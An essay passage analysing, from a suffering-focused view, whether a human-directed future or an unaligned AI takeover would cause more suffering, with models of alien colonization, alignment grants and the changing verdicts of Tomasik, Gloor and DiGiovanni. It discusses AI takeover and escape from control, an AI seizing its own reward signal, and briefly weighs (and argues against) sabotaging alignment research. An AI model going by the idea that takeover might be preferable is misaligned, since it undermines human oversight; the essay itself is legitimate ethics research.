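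Torres's argument applies more strongly to a human-directed future than to an unaligned one. An AI with fixed goals has a strong incentive to ensure its successors share them, and copies of a paperclip maximizer would have little to fight about. People could similarly agree on rules before they left and send aligned AIs to enforce them in every colony. This might keep the peace, but any cruelty in the rules would spread with the colonists.

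## What other civilizations would do with the same resources

Space may not stay empty if nobody from Earth expands into it. An alien civilization could reach the same stars later and build its own computers there, and the suffering in them would matter as much as suffering that humans or their AIs cause. So a person could expect human colonization to increase suffering, as Tomasik does with about 70% confidence, and still prefer it to leaving the stars to a civilization that would cause more suffering.

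### Tomasik's model

Tomasik built a small model of this choice in which negative numbers stand for suffering. The result is −0.5 if humane values control Earth's expansion and −1 if aliens colonize the region instead, because he supposes for the sake of argument that humans are kinder than a typical alien civilization. If *P* is the probability that aliens come if Earth sends nothing, colonizing from Earth is better when −0.5 > −*P*, or when *P* is more than 0.5.

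But humane values might not stay in control. Competition could wear them away, or a rogue AI could replace humans. Let *Q* be the probability of this, and suppose at first that such an expansion is as bad as an alien one. The two options are worth

Earth colonizes: −1 × *Q* − 0.5 × (1 − *Q*)

Earth does not: −1 × *P*

With *Q* = 0.5, the first line comes to −0.75, so colonizing from Earth is better only if *P* exceeds 0.75. Tomasik suspects that 0.5 is too low for *Q* because one dominant power has so often replaced another in Earth's history. If *Q* were 0.8, *P* would have to exceed 0.9.

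A rogue AI might cause more or less suffering than aliens would. Let *H* be the value of its expansion, and suppose that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to a rogue AI. The options are now worth

Earth colonizes: *H* × *Q* − 0.5 × (1 − *Q*)

Earth does not: *P* × (*H* × *Q* − 1 × (1 − *Q*))

and with *Q* = 0.5, colonizing from Earth is better if

*P* > (*H* − 0.5) / (*H* − 1)

| Value of a rogue AI's expansion (*H*) | Colonization from Earth | Alien colonization, if it happens | Colonizing from Earth is better if *P* exceeds |
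|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.75 |
| −10 | −5.25 | −5.5 | about 0.95 |

Human kindness improves the result by 0.25 in every row. If rogue AIs are terrible, this gain is small compared with the risk of releasing one into a region that might otherwise have stayed empty, so colonizing is worthwhile only if aliens are almost certain to come.

The assumption that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control of an AI matters a great deal. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that humans might be more likely to do so than intelligent ants, because humans might be worse at coordination, but they consider such judgements too specific to rely on. If aliens lost control only a quarter of the time and *H* were −10, alien colonization would be worth −3.25. Colonization from Earth would then be worse even if the aliens were certain to come.

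### When both futures expand

These thresholds apply to a choice between colonizing space and staying at home, but after a takeover, an unaligned AI would probably colonize space too. Aliens who arrived later would find the region occupied whether humans or the AI had directed Earth's expansion. *P* therefore largely cancels, leaving a comparison between −0.5 and *H*. If *H* is −0.3, the unaligned future contains less suffering, and if *H* is −1, the human-directed future does.

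*P* matters again if the unaligned AI might not expand. It could destroy itself in a war, for example, or have a goal that it can satisfy on Earth. If it expands with probability *s*, and *E* is the value of alien colonization, the expected value of the unaligned future is

*sH* + (1 − *s*)*P* × *E*

Suppose that *s* is 0.8, *H* is −0.6 and *E* is −1. The unaligned future is then worth −0.48 − 0.2*P*. If no aliens would come, this is −0.48, slightly better than the human-directed future's −0.5. If *P* is 0.5, it is −0.58, and the human-directed future is better. The two futures are equal when *P* is 0.1.

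This example depends on the two futures being close and on a fair chance that the AI doesn't expand into space. If *s* were 0.99, *P* could change the total by at most 0.01. MacAskill's view that AI would expand into space in essentially all takeover scenarios implies that *s* is near 1, so *P* probably has little effect in this way.

Wiser descendants might also stay at home if they concluded that colonization would cause too much suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this possibility adds fairly little value, because descendants good enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have colonized space relatively humanely anyway, while the indifferent or malicious agents who would cause most of the harm would not stop. In the model, if humane colonization is worth −0.5 and alien colonization −1, staying at home also increases expected suffering whenever *P* is above 0.5.

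The comparison could also change if whoever expands from Earth meets aliens. If a civilization cared about suffering, aliens could threaten to cause it in order to extract concessions. But that civilization might also pay an indifferent neighbour to use painless workers, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do. Tomasik expects that two civilizations could usually find trades that benefit both.

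Tomasik reports a suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld that an AI in sole control of Earth might still have to prepare for alien competitors. It might rush to build more powerful successors before it could verify that they shared its goals. A human-directed future could therefore lose its human values long before anyone met an alien. An unaligned AI could lose its goals too, but replacing one indifferent goal with another would probably affect suffering less.

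### How likely others are to arrive

Tomasik thought it hard to justify a value of *P* above 75%, given how little anyone knows about why we see no signs of other civilizations. Later research gives reasons for both lower and higher figures.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that we should not be surprised to see no other civilizations. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of suitable planets where life begins, with a single best guess for each. In a toy example, the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 makes that chance one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain about 100 civilizations and almost certainly not be empty. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead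 leaves the galaxy empty about 21% of the time, because a few very low factors make the product tiny.

The real factors are much more uncertain, especially the rate at which life begins. Using wide ranges for all of them, Sandberg and colleagues first estimated a 38% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. The failure to detect other civilizations raised this to between 39% and 85%, depending on which evidence they used. The apparent absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy raised it the most, while unsuccessful searches for signals from nearby stars made little difference.

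These percentages do not translate directly into *P*. A civilization near the edge of the observable universe might be too far away to ever arrive, and new civilizations could appear over the next few billion years. But if there is a good chance that intelligent life is this rare, it is hard to be more than 75% confident that someone else would come.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, reach a very different picture by asking why humans appeared so early. They assume that advanced life has to pass several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. With *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all within time *T* is proportional to

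*T*ⁿ

If there are six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life. Some small stars last for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear far in the future. The proposed explanation for why we appeared so early is that "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly and keep what they take, will soon fill the universe. Any civilization that evolves in unclaimed space must therefore do so before they arrive.

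Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We do not see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light. If their light had reached us, they would probably have arrived soon afterwards, and humans might never have evolved. In this model *P* is close to 1, because another civilization eventually takes any resources Earth leaves unclaimed.

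The argument depends on humans being early. They would not look early if evolution needed only one or two hard steps and planets around the longest-lived stars could not support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues answer that many reasons for calling those planets uninhabitable assume that life must follow a path like Earth's, and that these reasons would fail if life could develop on ocean worlds. That is a fair reply, but their figures are conditional on grabby aliens existing and do not give the probability that grabby aliens are the right explanation. Someone who gave the model a 50% chance, and otherwise expected nobody to come, would put *P* at about 0.5.

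Our failure to see other civilizations may also be weaker evidence of their absence than it seems. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that observations count against conspicuous galaxy-wide civilizations but do not rule out machines that expand quietly. This matters most for the 85% figure from Sandberg and colleagues, which relies on nobody having settled nearby. They acknowledge that a systematic failure to recognize aliens would move their results back towards the starting estimate.

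Maxime Riché estimates the share of an Earth-originating civilization's resources that other civilizations would use in its absence, which is closer to what the model needs. Riché's best guess is 84%, based on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, and a more conservative figure is 64%. With *Q* = 0.5 and *H* = −1, the model would favour colonizing from Earth at 84% but not at 64%.

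Both figures depend on a disputed way of making decisions, so the 84% is not simply the probability that aliens will come. If the universe is large enough, it may contain exact copies of humanity that make the same choices we do. Riché counts the resources that the descendants of all these copies would get. This gives more weight to possible universes where civilizations are common, because they contain more copies. Riché finds that the claim that other civilizations would take most of the resources is largely wrong for someone who counts only the direct effects of their own actions.

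Earth might produce another technological species if humans died out, which would raise the figures. But resources might decay before latecomers could use them, which would lower the figures.

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché combines the claim that others would take most of the resources with the hypothesis that humanity's civilization would produce about as much value as theirs. If both hold, it matters less whether anyone from Earth expands and more what values guide any expansion. An AI takeover mostly affects those values, which is why *P* has so little influence on the comparison between human direction and takeover.

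### Whether humans are kinder than aliens

Tomasik gives two reasons why humans may be more compassionate than an average civilization. Humans seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, and people tend to agree with the morals of the society that raised them more than with those of a random alien society. But he concedes that any technologically advanced species would probably share some of the causes of human empathy.

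His second reason has little bearing on suffering, because a society can share our values and still cause great pain. Aliens with no love of wilderness might seem cold to us, but they would have no reason to fill their computers with simulated predators. Because humans tend to simulate minds like their own, alien colonization could even be better than −0.5.

In a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay, DiGiovanni considered how natural selection might shape alien values. If humans care about strangers because cooperation helped their ancestors survive, other species that build civilizations have probably gone through something similar. They might care about suffering roughly as much as humans do and share the human urge to spread life. If impartial concern is instead the product of unusual cultures, humans may have been lucky. But those cultures may have had economic causes that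 would arise elsewhere too.

Human history doesn't settle whether another civilization would cause more or less suffering than humans would with the same resources. People's moral concern has widened, but they have also built factory farms, and their capacity for planned aggression is unusual among primates. There is no other civilization to compare them with.

Selection could continue after a species reaches space. Only civilizations that want to expand would compete for resources there, and the fastest would get the most, which might favour ruthlessness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that long competition selects for patience rather than selfishness, because an agent that wants to help others in a billion years has as much reason to gather resources now as a selfish one. Carl Shulman adds that altruists would be only slightly slower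 in a race to colonize space.

Tomasik accepts Christiano's reasoning, but points out that humane values have only mild influence over the present world. He would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. Competition would put similar pressure on human colonists, so it may make human and alien civilizations more alike. If so, *E* would be close to the value of a human expansion, and Tomasik's assumption that aliens are twice as bad would be too pessimistic.

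### Would human survival reduce suffering?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people who expect human colonization to be bad should worry even more about the alternatives. They describe nonhuman colonization with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *r*, is the nonhumans' ratio of value to disvalue, divided by the human ratio. The second, *a*, is the total amount of value and disvalue they create, divided by the human total.

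Someone who cares only about suffering can use the same numbers to compare the disvalue alone. If humans create *k* units of value for each unit of disvalue, then

nonhuman disvalue / human disvalue = *a*(*k* + 1) / (*rk* + 1)

If *k* is 9 and *r* is 0.5, nonhumans who create as much value and disvalue in total as humans (*a* = 1) create about 1.8 times as much disvalue. If they create half as much in total, they create about 0.9 times as much disvalue. So aliens could have worse values and still cause less suffering if they used more of their resources for things that have nothing to do with minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that alien colonization might often look nearly neutral for this reason. They reply that a pessimist would still find it worse than an empty universe, which is true but doesn't make it worse than human colonization.

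DiGiovanni gives a simpler condition for human survival to reduce suffering. If nonhumans would colonize space with probability *p* after human extinction, and their colonization would be *x* times as bad as a human one, then *x* must be greater than 1/*p*. At *p* = 0.5, nonhumans must be more than twice as bad, as in Tomasik's first calculation. They would also arrive later, perhaps by billions of years, so they could reach less of the universe. If they could reach only 80% of what humans could, they would have to be more than 2.5 times as bad in the part they reached. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone has good enough evidence that nonhumans would be that much worse.

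Human colonists might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough estimate of this benefit, which they call a wild guess. They give a 20% chance that people will discover that the universe is already full of beings or things they care about. In that case, a quarter of altruistic spending would go towards reducing existing harm. They also assume that people will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on cruel ones. As shares of this combined spending, the estimate gives

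new harm: 1/40 = 2.5%

harm relieved: 0.2 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) = about 5%

Human colonists would therefore relieve about twice as much harm as they created. DiGiovanni accepts the other assumptions but puts the ratio of altruistic to cruel spending at 10 to 1 at most, because many efforts to help would aim to create more life, which could add to suffering. With his ratio, new harm is 10% and relieved harm is 4.5%, so colonization does more than twice as much harm as good. Harm and good are equal at a ratio of 21 to 1, and nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between 10 and 40.

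The estimate also leaves out new suffering that is a by-product of ordinary projects. Including it would make human colonization look worse, but not necessarily worse than AI takeover, which would also cause such suffering.

An unaligned AI would not set out to rescue suffering aliens, but it might dismantle their planets for material. Tomasik considers whether a paperclip maximizer would reduce suffering by wiping out alien wildlife as it spread. Suffering among its own workers and in its experiments could outweigh that benefit, but human colonists might leave the same animals alone. The prospect of rescue missions is therefore a weaker reason to prefer human control to AI takeover than to prefer human colonization to leaving space alone. DiGiovanni compared unaligned AI with human colonists directly and very tentatively thought it plausible that the AI would cause slightly less suffering.

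## Whether the comparison settles support for alignment research

Knowing that a human-directed future would contain less suffering than an unaligned one wouldn't be enough to decide whether to fund alignment research. A grant can only slightly change the probabilities of various outcomes, and it may make near misses, in which an AI is almost aligned, more likely.

### An example with three outcomes

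In an invented example, an aligned AI would cause 20 units of suffering, an unaligned AI with goals far from human values would cause 100, and a near miss would cause 1,000. Grant A pays for research on teaching AIs what people value. It lowers the probability of the unaligned outcome by three percentage points, but one of those points goes to near misses because the teaching sometimes goes slightly wrong. Grant B pays for research on detecting reversed or distorted goals, and it moves one percentage point from near misses to the aligned outcome.

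| Outcome | Suffering | Probability now | With grant A | With grant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 100 | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| Near miss | 1,000 | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| Aligned | 20 | 30% | 32% | 31% |
| Expected suffering | | 166 | 173.4 | 156.2 |

The aligned outcome has the least suffering and grant A makes it more likely, yet expected suffering rises by 7.4 units. Each point that moves from the unaligned outcome to the aligned one saves 0.8 units, while each point that moves to a near miss adds 9. If *U*, *N* and *A* are the amounts of suffering in the unaligned, near-miss and aligned outcomes, research that makes the unaligned outcome less likely does harm when the share of that probability going to near misses exceeds

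(*U* − *A*) / (*N* − *A*)

which here is 80/980, or about one in twelve.

Complete success would cut expected suffering from 166 units to 20, so alignment research as a whole could be worthwhile even if the next grant did harm. The ranking can also make a helpful grant look harmful. If an aligned AI would cause 150 units, more than an unaligned one, Grant B would still reduce expected suffering by 8.5 units, because it replaces near misses with something much less bad.

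Real research affects more outcomes than the three in the example. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since people can use an AI to seize power only if it reliably does what they want. They think some alignment methods could avoid this in principle, and they recommend good governance and AI control alongside alignment. They discuss catastrophes in general and do not estimate suffering. In the example, if one in ten aligned AIs obeyed a tyrant and caused 500 units, the average for aligned outcomes would rise from 20 to 68. Research like grant A would then do harm if more than about one in 29 of the unaligned outcomes it prevented became near misses.

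### Michael St. Jules's question

In an online forum, Michael St. Jules (2021) asked, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* Most safety work also makes human extinction less likely. Some futures in which an AI kills everyone might contain little suffering, especially if a single AI takes over, has no interest in minds or use for them, and meets no rivals that care about suffering. Preventing extinction could then replace a fairly empty future with one that has many more minds.

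Steven Byrnes replied that the fairly empty future was probably never likely. He distinguished an AI that tries to do what a person wants, one that tries to do something weirdly and vaguely related to it, and one with random goals. Every developer wants an AI that does what they ask, and Byrnes expected the obvious techniques to be good enough to avoid random goals but not to succeed fully. He compared this to a game of darts in which the bullseye is worth a lot, some other parts of the board have terrible scores, and missing the board scores zero. Someone who would otherwise miss the board might do harm by improving their aim a little, but someone who is sure to hit the board should aim better.

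If Byrnes is right, grant B is a better model of safety research than grant A. He warned that his answer applied only to the kind of AI he expected, and that other kinds might well end up with random goals. His premise is more plausible for today's language models because they are trained on human text, though less so if developers come to rely mainly on rewarding models for solving problems.

Tomasik reasons similarly about brain emulations, which are digital copies of human brains. They would have human drives and would usually want to colonize space, so an unsafe emulation would probably not be one of the milder kinds of unaligned AI. He therefore considers making emulations safer and more humane a safe bet for people who want to reduce suffering.

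St. Jules doubted both parts of Byrnes's answer, suggesting that there might be a continuum between random goals and full alignment, and that moving along any part of it could make an AI more interested in creating minds or bring it into conflict with others. Daniel Kokotajlo, another respondent, agreed that research on teaching AIs human values carries a particular risk, because it could give an AI a description of the worst outcomes.

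Byrnes answered that safety research also includes asking whether anyone should give an AI human values. He imagined two teams with an hour to prepare for an unfamiliar board game. One studies the rulebook and the other watches television. Neither gets any feedback before the game, but he would bet on the team that studied. This is a good reply to the idea that planning is useless without feedback. But it assumes that the planners are aiming at the outcome in question, which here is less suffering. A researcher who aims to prevent extinction could plan very well and still increase suffering. The analogy works better for research aimed at s-risks, such as Byrnes's example of studying what happens if an error reverses an AI's goal.

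By the end of the exchange, Byrnes and St. Jules mainly disagreed about what share of technical safety research could do harm. Byrnes thought most of it would help on some plausible views and do no harm on any. St. Jules thought much more of it could do harm on some views, partly because other people might use published work on human values to build a riskier AI, whatever the researchers recommended. He wanted a portfolio in which some projects make up for the harm others might do. Funding both grants in the example would bring expected suffering to 163.6 units, slightly below the original 166. But a donor has to know roughly how large each effect is to get the balance right.

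One respondent, Ofer, favoured reducing extinction risk because it gives humanity a better chance to reflect at length before deciding what to do with the universe. Ofer also warned that people who have built careers in AI safety, Ofer included, are probably biased towards thinking that the work does good.

### Cooperation with people who want a human-directed future

Someone who believed that alignment research increases expected suffering would still have reasons not to oppose it. Most people want humans to direct the future, and hardly anyone wants an AI to take over. Tomasik argues similarly about space colonization. He guesses that someone will develop the necessary technology whatever critics do, and that stopping everyone would take extreme measures. Those who carry on, who will tend to be the people who most want to colonize space, will end up with most of the world's power.

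Tomasik therefore suggests a compromise in which people who want to reduce suffering let others pursue their plans in exchange for stronger safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife or running cruel simulations. If the future would contain 100 units of suffering by default, a campaign with a 1% chance of preventing all of it would prevent 1 unit on average, while a compromise with a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of it would prevent 5. The compromise also looks better if colonization turns out to reduce suffering, which he thinks is about 30% likely.

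Confrontation could also damage the cause of reducing suffering. Tomasik points out that Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo, and that people sometimes associate critics of technology with the Unabomber. Nearly everyone already wants to prevent suffering, but he fears a hostile campaign would turn "suffering reducers" into a term of abuse. Sabotaging alignment research in the hope of a less painful AI takeover would be an extreme form of confrontation, so this argument counts strongly against it.

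The safeguards might require little sacrifice from the other side. Gloor suggests that an AI whose goal is to create as many happy minds as possible might avoid most of the suffering it would cause along the way by giving up no more than about 15% of those minds. People who care about happiness and also dislike suffering might accept that loss even without a bargain.

It is less clear that the other side would keep its promises. Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each side gains in any single round by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the most successful strategies were never the first to cheat. Tomasik recommends never cheating first, but being willing to withdraw cooperation temporarily if the other side ignores concerns about suffering.

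This works only if the players expect to meet again. In Axelrod's game, each player scored 3 when both cooperated and 1 when both cheated, and a player who cheated a cooperator scored 5. Against an opponent who never forgives, cooperating pays if

3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

where *w* is the chance of another round. This holds when *w* is at least 50%. Once people have an aligned AI that can do whatever they want, they may never again need anything from a small group worried about suffering. The last round would then come just as the safeguards started to matter most. Tomasik himself says that powerful agents may stop caring about weak ones unless strong, stable social pressures make them care.

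Also, nobody can agree to a compromise on behalf of the other side. A donor who agrees to one today cannot bind AI companies, governments or people born in a thousand years, and an AI that escaped human control would have no reason to honour the agreement.

These problems favour concessions that people can deliver early. Two donors who were about to fund opposing campaigns can both give the money to a project they agree on, as Tomasik suggests, and neither has to trust the other for long. Developers can add a test for reversed goals before they train a powerful AI. A safeguard already built into an AI might survive even if its owners later lost interest in the bargain. *The case for suffering focused AI governance* (2026) recommends something similar for public policy, which is to check whether existing governance proposals, usually aimed at goals like national security or preventing extinction,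 would also reduce suffering, and to change those that would not.

The argument from cooperation gives suffering-focused donors a stronger reason not to oppose alignment research than to fund it. They can respect other people's wish for a human-directed future while spending their own money on safeguards that nobody else is funding.

### Making failures less terrible

Gloor came to think that it may not matter much whether AI safety as a whole reduces suffering, because the field is broad enough that donors can fund the parts that do. In his essay on the Reducing Suffering website, Tomasik likewise expects that promoting research on avoiding near misses would achieve more than increasing or decreasing ordinary alignment research.

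Gloor calls his approach "fail-safe". He argues that an AI would produce something close to utopia only if the right people built it, found a good description of their values, worked out how to give the AI those values, and protected it against many failures that are hard to predict. If each of these had an independent 70% chance of success, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. A fail-safe measure tries to reduce suffering in the other 76% of cases.

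In the three-outcome example, a measure that halved the suffering in a near miss would prevent 50 units of suffering without changing any of the probabilities. It would also make ordinary alignment research safer to support, because research like grant A would do harm only if more than one in six of the unaligned outcomes it prevented became near misses, instead of one in twelve.

Gloor proposes comparing methods of giving an AI values by how bad the outcome would be if each failed at its weakest point. Gloor also proposes using "dummy goals" in early AI research. Such a goal would be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress, and would lead to a decent outcome in the unlikely event that the AI suddenly became superintelligent. Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to threats.

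Gloor also suggests concentrating on the types of AI that would fail worst. He worries about AIs trained by reinforcement learning, because one might take control of its own reward signal and give itself the maximum reward forever. It might still colonize space to protect itself, and like other AIs with easily satisfied goals, it would have ample resources to spare for simulations that contain suffering. Research on interrupting such AIs might prevent more suffering than research on types that fail more mildly.

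Tomasik's preference for minimizers over maximizers is another fail-safe idea. If developers chose designs that would become minimizers when control failed, they could reduce expected suffering even if failure remained just as likely.

However, much depends on what the AI minimizes. An AI designed to minimize suffering would be the worst choice if a sign error reversed its goal, because it would then maximize suffering. An AI designed to minimize cancer would, if reversed, try to grow as many tumours as possible, which might not require any minds. Even without such an error, a minimizer might colonize space and run painful simulations.

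Gloor's backup goals would take over if an AI's main goal failed certain safety checks. They could backfire in a similar way, because a simple, unambitious goal may be easy to satisfy, leaving the AI with spare resources. A good backup would therefore have to limit both the AI's goal and how it uses those resources.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose the backup goal in the example leads to 100 units of suffering, and the checks are so strict that this outcome replaces every aligned AI as well as every near miss. Expected suffering still falls from 166 units to 100. Someone who cares only about suffering might accept this, but it would destroy the future that most other people want. Those people would insist on looser checks, which would let more near misses through.

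Developers who are careless about safety may not adopt any of these measures. Gloor expects near misses to be the easiest failures to make less harmful, because the people who might cause them already worry about safety. He also cautions that work on a particular type of AI must not speed up its development, especially if that type is hard to control. Safeguards could speed up development indirectly by making developers bolder. If halving the suffering in a near miss led developers to take risks that doubled its probability, the expected suffering from near misses would stay the same.

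## How suffering-focused researchers changed their verdicts

Tomasik has changed his mind more than once about whether alignment research reduces suffering, and his donations show when. From 2009 to 2013 he gave $12,000 a year to charity, because his employer, Microsoft, matched gifts up to that amount. According to the donation history on his website, Reducing Suffering, he had known since 2006 about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI safety group, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought it neglected animals and paid too little attention to suffering but plausibly did more good than harm. In 2009 he gave it money earmarked for a research topic more focused on suffering than its usual work.

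In 2010 and 2011 he gave to Vegan Outreach instead. He had begun to worry that the institute's efforts to prevent human extinction might increase suffering, and he wasn't sure whether a paperclip maximizer would be better or worse than a "friendly" AI, meaning one that is safe and shares human values. This uncertainty was enough for him to switch because he trusted Vegan Outreach more. He hoped that people who came to care about farmed animals would eventually want to help wild ones too. He doesn't explain why he began to worry, but his essay on the risks of space colonization also dates from 2011.

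By 2014 Tomasik was endorsing MIRI. His reasoning now included the argument for compromise between people with different values, the subject of a 2013 essay listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. He came to think that MIRI's work could benefit people with all sorts of values. One of MIRI's ideas was "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI follows humanity's idealized values, and he saw this as a step towards a good compromise between moral views.

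He had reversed his recommendation twice, but he still didn't know which AI would cause more suffering. In a table rating the kinds of charity he had supported, he described MIRI's effect as very positive with high variance, but wrote that it was not obvious whether friendly AI was better or worse than a paperclip maximizer. He also didn't favour all work on catastrophic risks. He was ambivalent about the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and thought promoting recovery after disasters seemed quite harmful.

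### Tomasik's odds and later recommendations

In a forum comment, Tomasik put the chance that MIRI was good by negative utilitarian standards at about 70%, and the chance that it was bad at about 30%. He used the name MIRI, which the institute adopted in 2013, so the comment cannot be older than that. He also sketched a calculation. Suppose an uncontrolled AI has enough computing power to run 10^30 humans for 10^10 years and spends a share of 10^−15 of it on hells. If MIRI has a one in ten million chance of preventing this, then in expectation it prevents

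10^30 × 10^10 × 10^−15 × 10^−7 = 10^18

years of life in hell. Even with a total budget of $1 billion, that is a billion years per dollar. Tomasik recommended discounting the result heavily, since estimates this large are usually wrong, and thought MIRI would still look very promising.

The calculation includes only the benefit. If MIRI's research had a one in ten million chance of causing hells on the same scale, the harm would equal the benefit. On Tomasik's odds, the expected effect is negative if MIRI would cause more than about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as much suffering in the bad case as it would prevent in the good one. His later essay on near misses favours research on avoiding them and describes failures that could easily exceed that ratio.

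When Tomasik last substantially updated his donation recommendations, in May 2018, his top choice was the Foundational Research Institute, which he had co-founded to study how to reduce suffering. In a note added in June 2022, he put the Center for Reducing Suffering first, closely followed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Foundational Research Institute's successor. He advised both organizations. He ranked the Center for Reducing Suffering higher because it needed money more, so the order doesn't reflect a view about AI. He did not mention MIRI. He may have lost confidence in it, or he may have preferred organizations that worked on s-risks directly.

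His plan for his own donations differed from his recommendation for reducing the most expected suffering. He planned to give his wealth mainly to animal welfare charities, and his favourite was the Humane Slaughter Association. He wrote that work on the far future can feel very abstract and that it is hard to know whether its effect is even good on balance. He wanted to do some good he could be surer of, so that he wouldn't feel he might be wasting his life on speculation.

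### The Foundational Research Institute and Gloor's 2018 verdict

In its early years, the Foundational Research Institute mostly asked which questions mattered. In 2014, Tomasik thought that people who wanted to reduce suffering should spend several years on research before committing to many concrete projects. The institute's writers covered suffering subroutines, arms races and moral compromise. In a summary of his 2014 essay on AI and future suffering, Tomasik left open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would be worse, and called AI safety an important field regardless.

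In a 2016 essay, the institute gave a more definite reason to concentrate on AI. It argued that an advanced AI would be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals, so influencing those goals might be one of the few ways to affect the very distant future. Gloor proposed his fail-safe approach the same year. These changes came from arguments about hypothetical machines, and the publications don't present them as responses to new AI systems.

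In 2018, Gloor judged alignment research probably positive for people mainly concerned with preventing bad outcomes, though with high variance. Tomasik's 2014 endorsement had rested on compromise, whereas Gloor argued from what the AIs would do. An AI that cared about suffering might still run simulations of history, but it would run fewer or less detailed ones, and it would accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happier.

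Against this, Gloor weighed near misses, developers with cruel or muddled values, and threats against an AI that shared human values. He thought most failed attempts at alignment would contain about as much suffering as an ordinary unaligned future, while a few might contain far more. His verdict on alignment work therefore depended on how much care researchers took to avoid the worst failures. He expected the field to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if they paid little attention to them, and strongly positive if they took great care. Like Yudkowsky, he favoured starting with a limited AI, which in his version would make the world more stable and prevent arms races.

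He was less supportive of preventing other causes of extinction. Eliminating biological and nuclear risk would make space colonization somewhat more likely, and he tentatively thought that the gain in stability would not outweigh the added risk of suffering. But he opposed increasing extinction risk, and considered efforts to reduce it part of a fair compromise with people who hold other values.

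The Effective Altruism Foundation, the institute's parent organization, recommended itself first in its *Donation Recommendations 2018* (2018). Donors might reasonably discount that advice, but the foundation admitted that it had found it hard to identify any intervention or organization it could be confident would reduce s-risks, so it thought donors should pay for more research. It also ran a fund for outside projects, which had made only two grants.

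The foundation recommended MIRI to donors who preferred a specific outside organization, because it thought MIRI's approach to alignment was the most likely to produce safeguards against the very worst outcomes. That approach was "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. A donor could accept this reasoning and still think that most alignment research did nothing to reduce suffering.

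The foundation also roughly estimated that very good futures were only about 100 times as likely as very bad ones. Gloor guessed, very roughly, that preventing bad futures becomes the priority for someone who gives extreme suffering about 100 times the weight of extreme happiness, though he sometimes said 1,000 to be cautious. The two figures of 100 are consistent, because if the good and bad futures are equally large, a weight of 100 exactly offsets a probability 100 times smaller. However, both estimates came from the same small group of researchers, so their agreement is not much evidence that either is right. Neither estimate separates aligned futures from unaligned ones.

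### The turn to conflict between AIs

By 2018 the foundation already preferred technical work on preventing conflict between AIs over efforts to widen people's moral circle, because the technical work seemed a more direct way to influence AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk made conflict the subject of its 2020 research agenda. Some of the ideas were older. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and in 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo described "commitment races", in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. The reasons for this change of subject are less clear from the Center's publications, but they appear to have been mainly theoretical, since the 2020 agenda drew on game theory, international relations and decision theory as well as machine learning.

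Success at alignment leaves much of the problem unsolved if two AIs can each obey their owners perfectly and still go to war. In 2022 Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni published a series of posts on when technical work on AI conflict would make a difference, both if developers succeeded at alignment and if they failed.

In a 2023 guide, DiGiovanni applied a similar distinction to s-risks in general and concluded that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent them. DiGiovanni acknowledged that alignment would remove an immediate danger and leave people in a better position to think about how to settle space without causing suffering. But aligned AI might also spread sentient life, serve malevolent people or pursue goals slightly different from the intended ones. DiGiovanni therefore thought alignment research was unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. Research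 on cooperation between AIs was arguably more robust, and fewer people were working on it.

DiGiovanni's verdict is compatible with Gloor's "probably positive", though it sounds more pessimistic. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 30% chance of causing 10. Its expected effect is to prevent 4 units, so someone following Gloor's approach could call it probably good. Someone who wants a project to look good under every plausible set of assumptions would not call it robust. DiGiovanni largely weighed the considerations Gloor had listed five years earlier, so much of the apparent change came from a stricter standard.

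Gloor also became less favourable towards alignment research. In 2023, he found it hard to tell whether more of it would increase or decrease s-risks, partly because it was hard to work out what would happen without it. AI companies would try to align their systems even if every altruistic researcher stopped, so the alternative might be a clumsier attempt at alignment rather than an AI with random goals. This uncertainty troubled him less because he expected general alignment work to have a smaller effect, good or bad, than research aimed at the worst outcomes.

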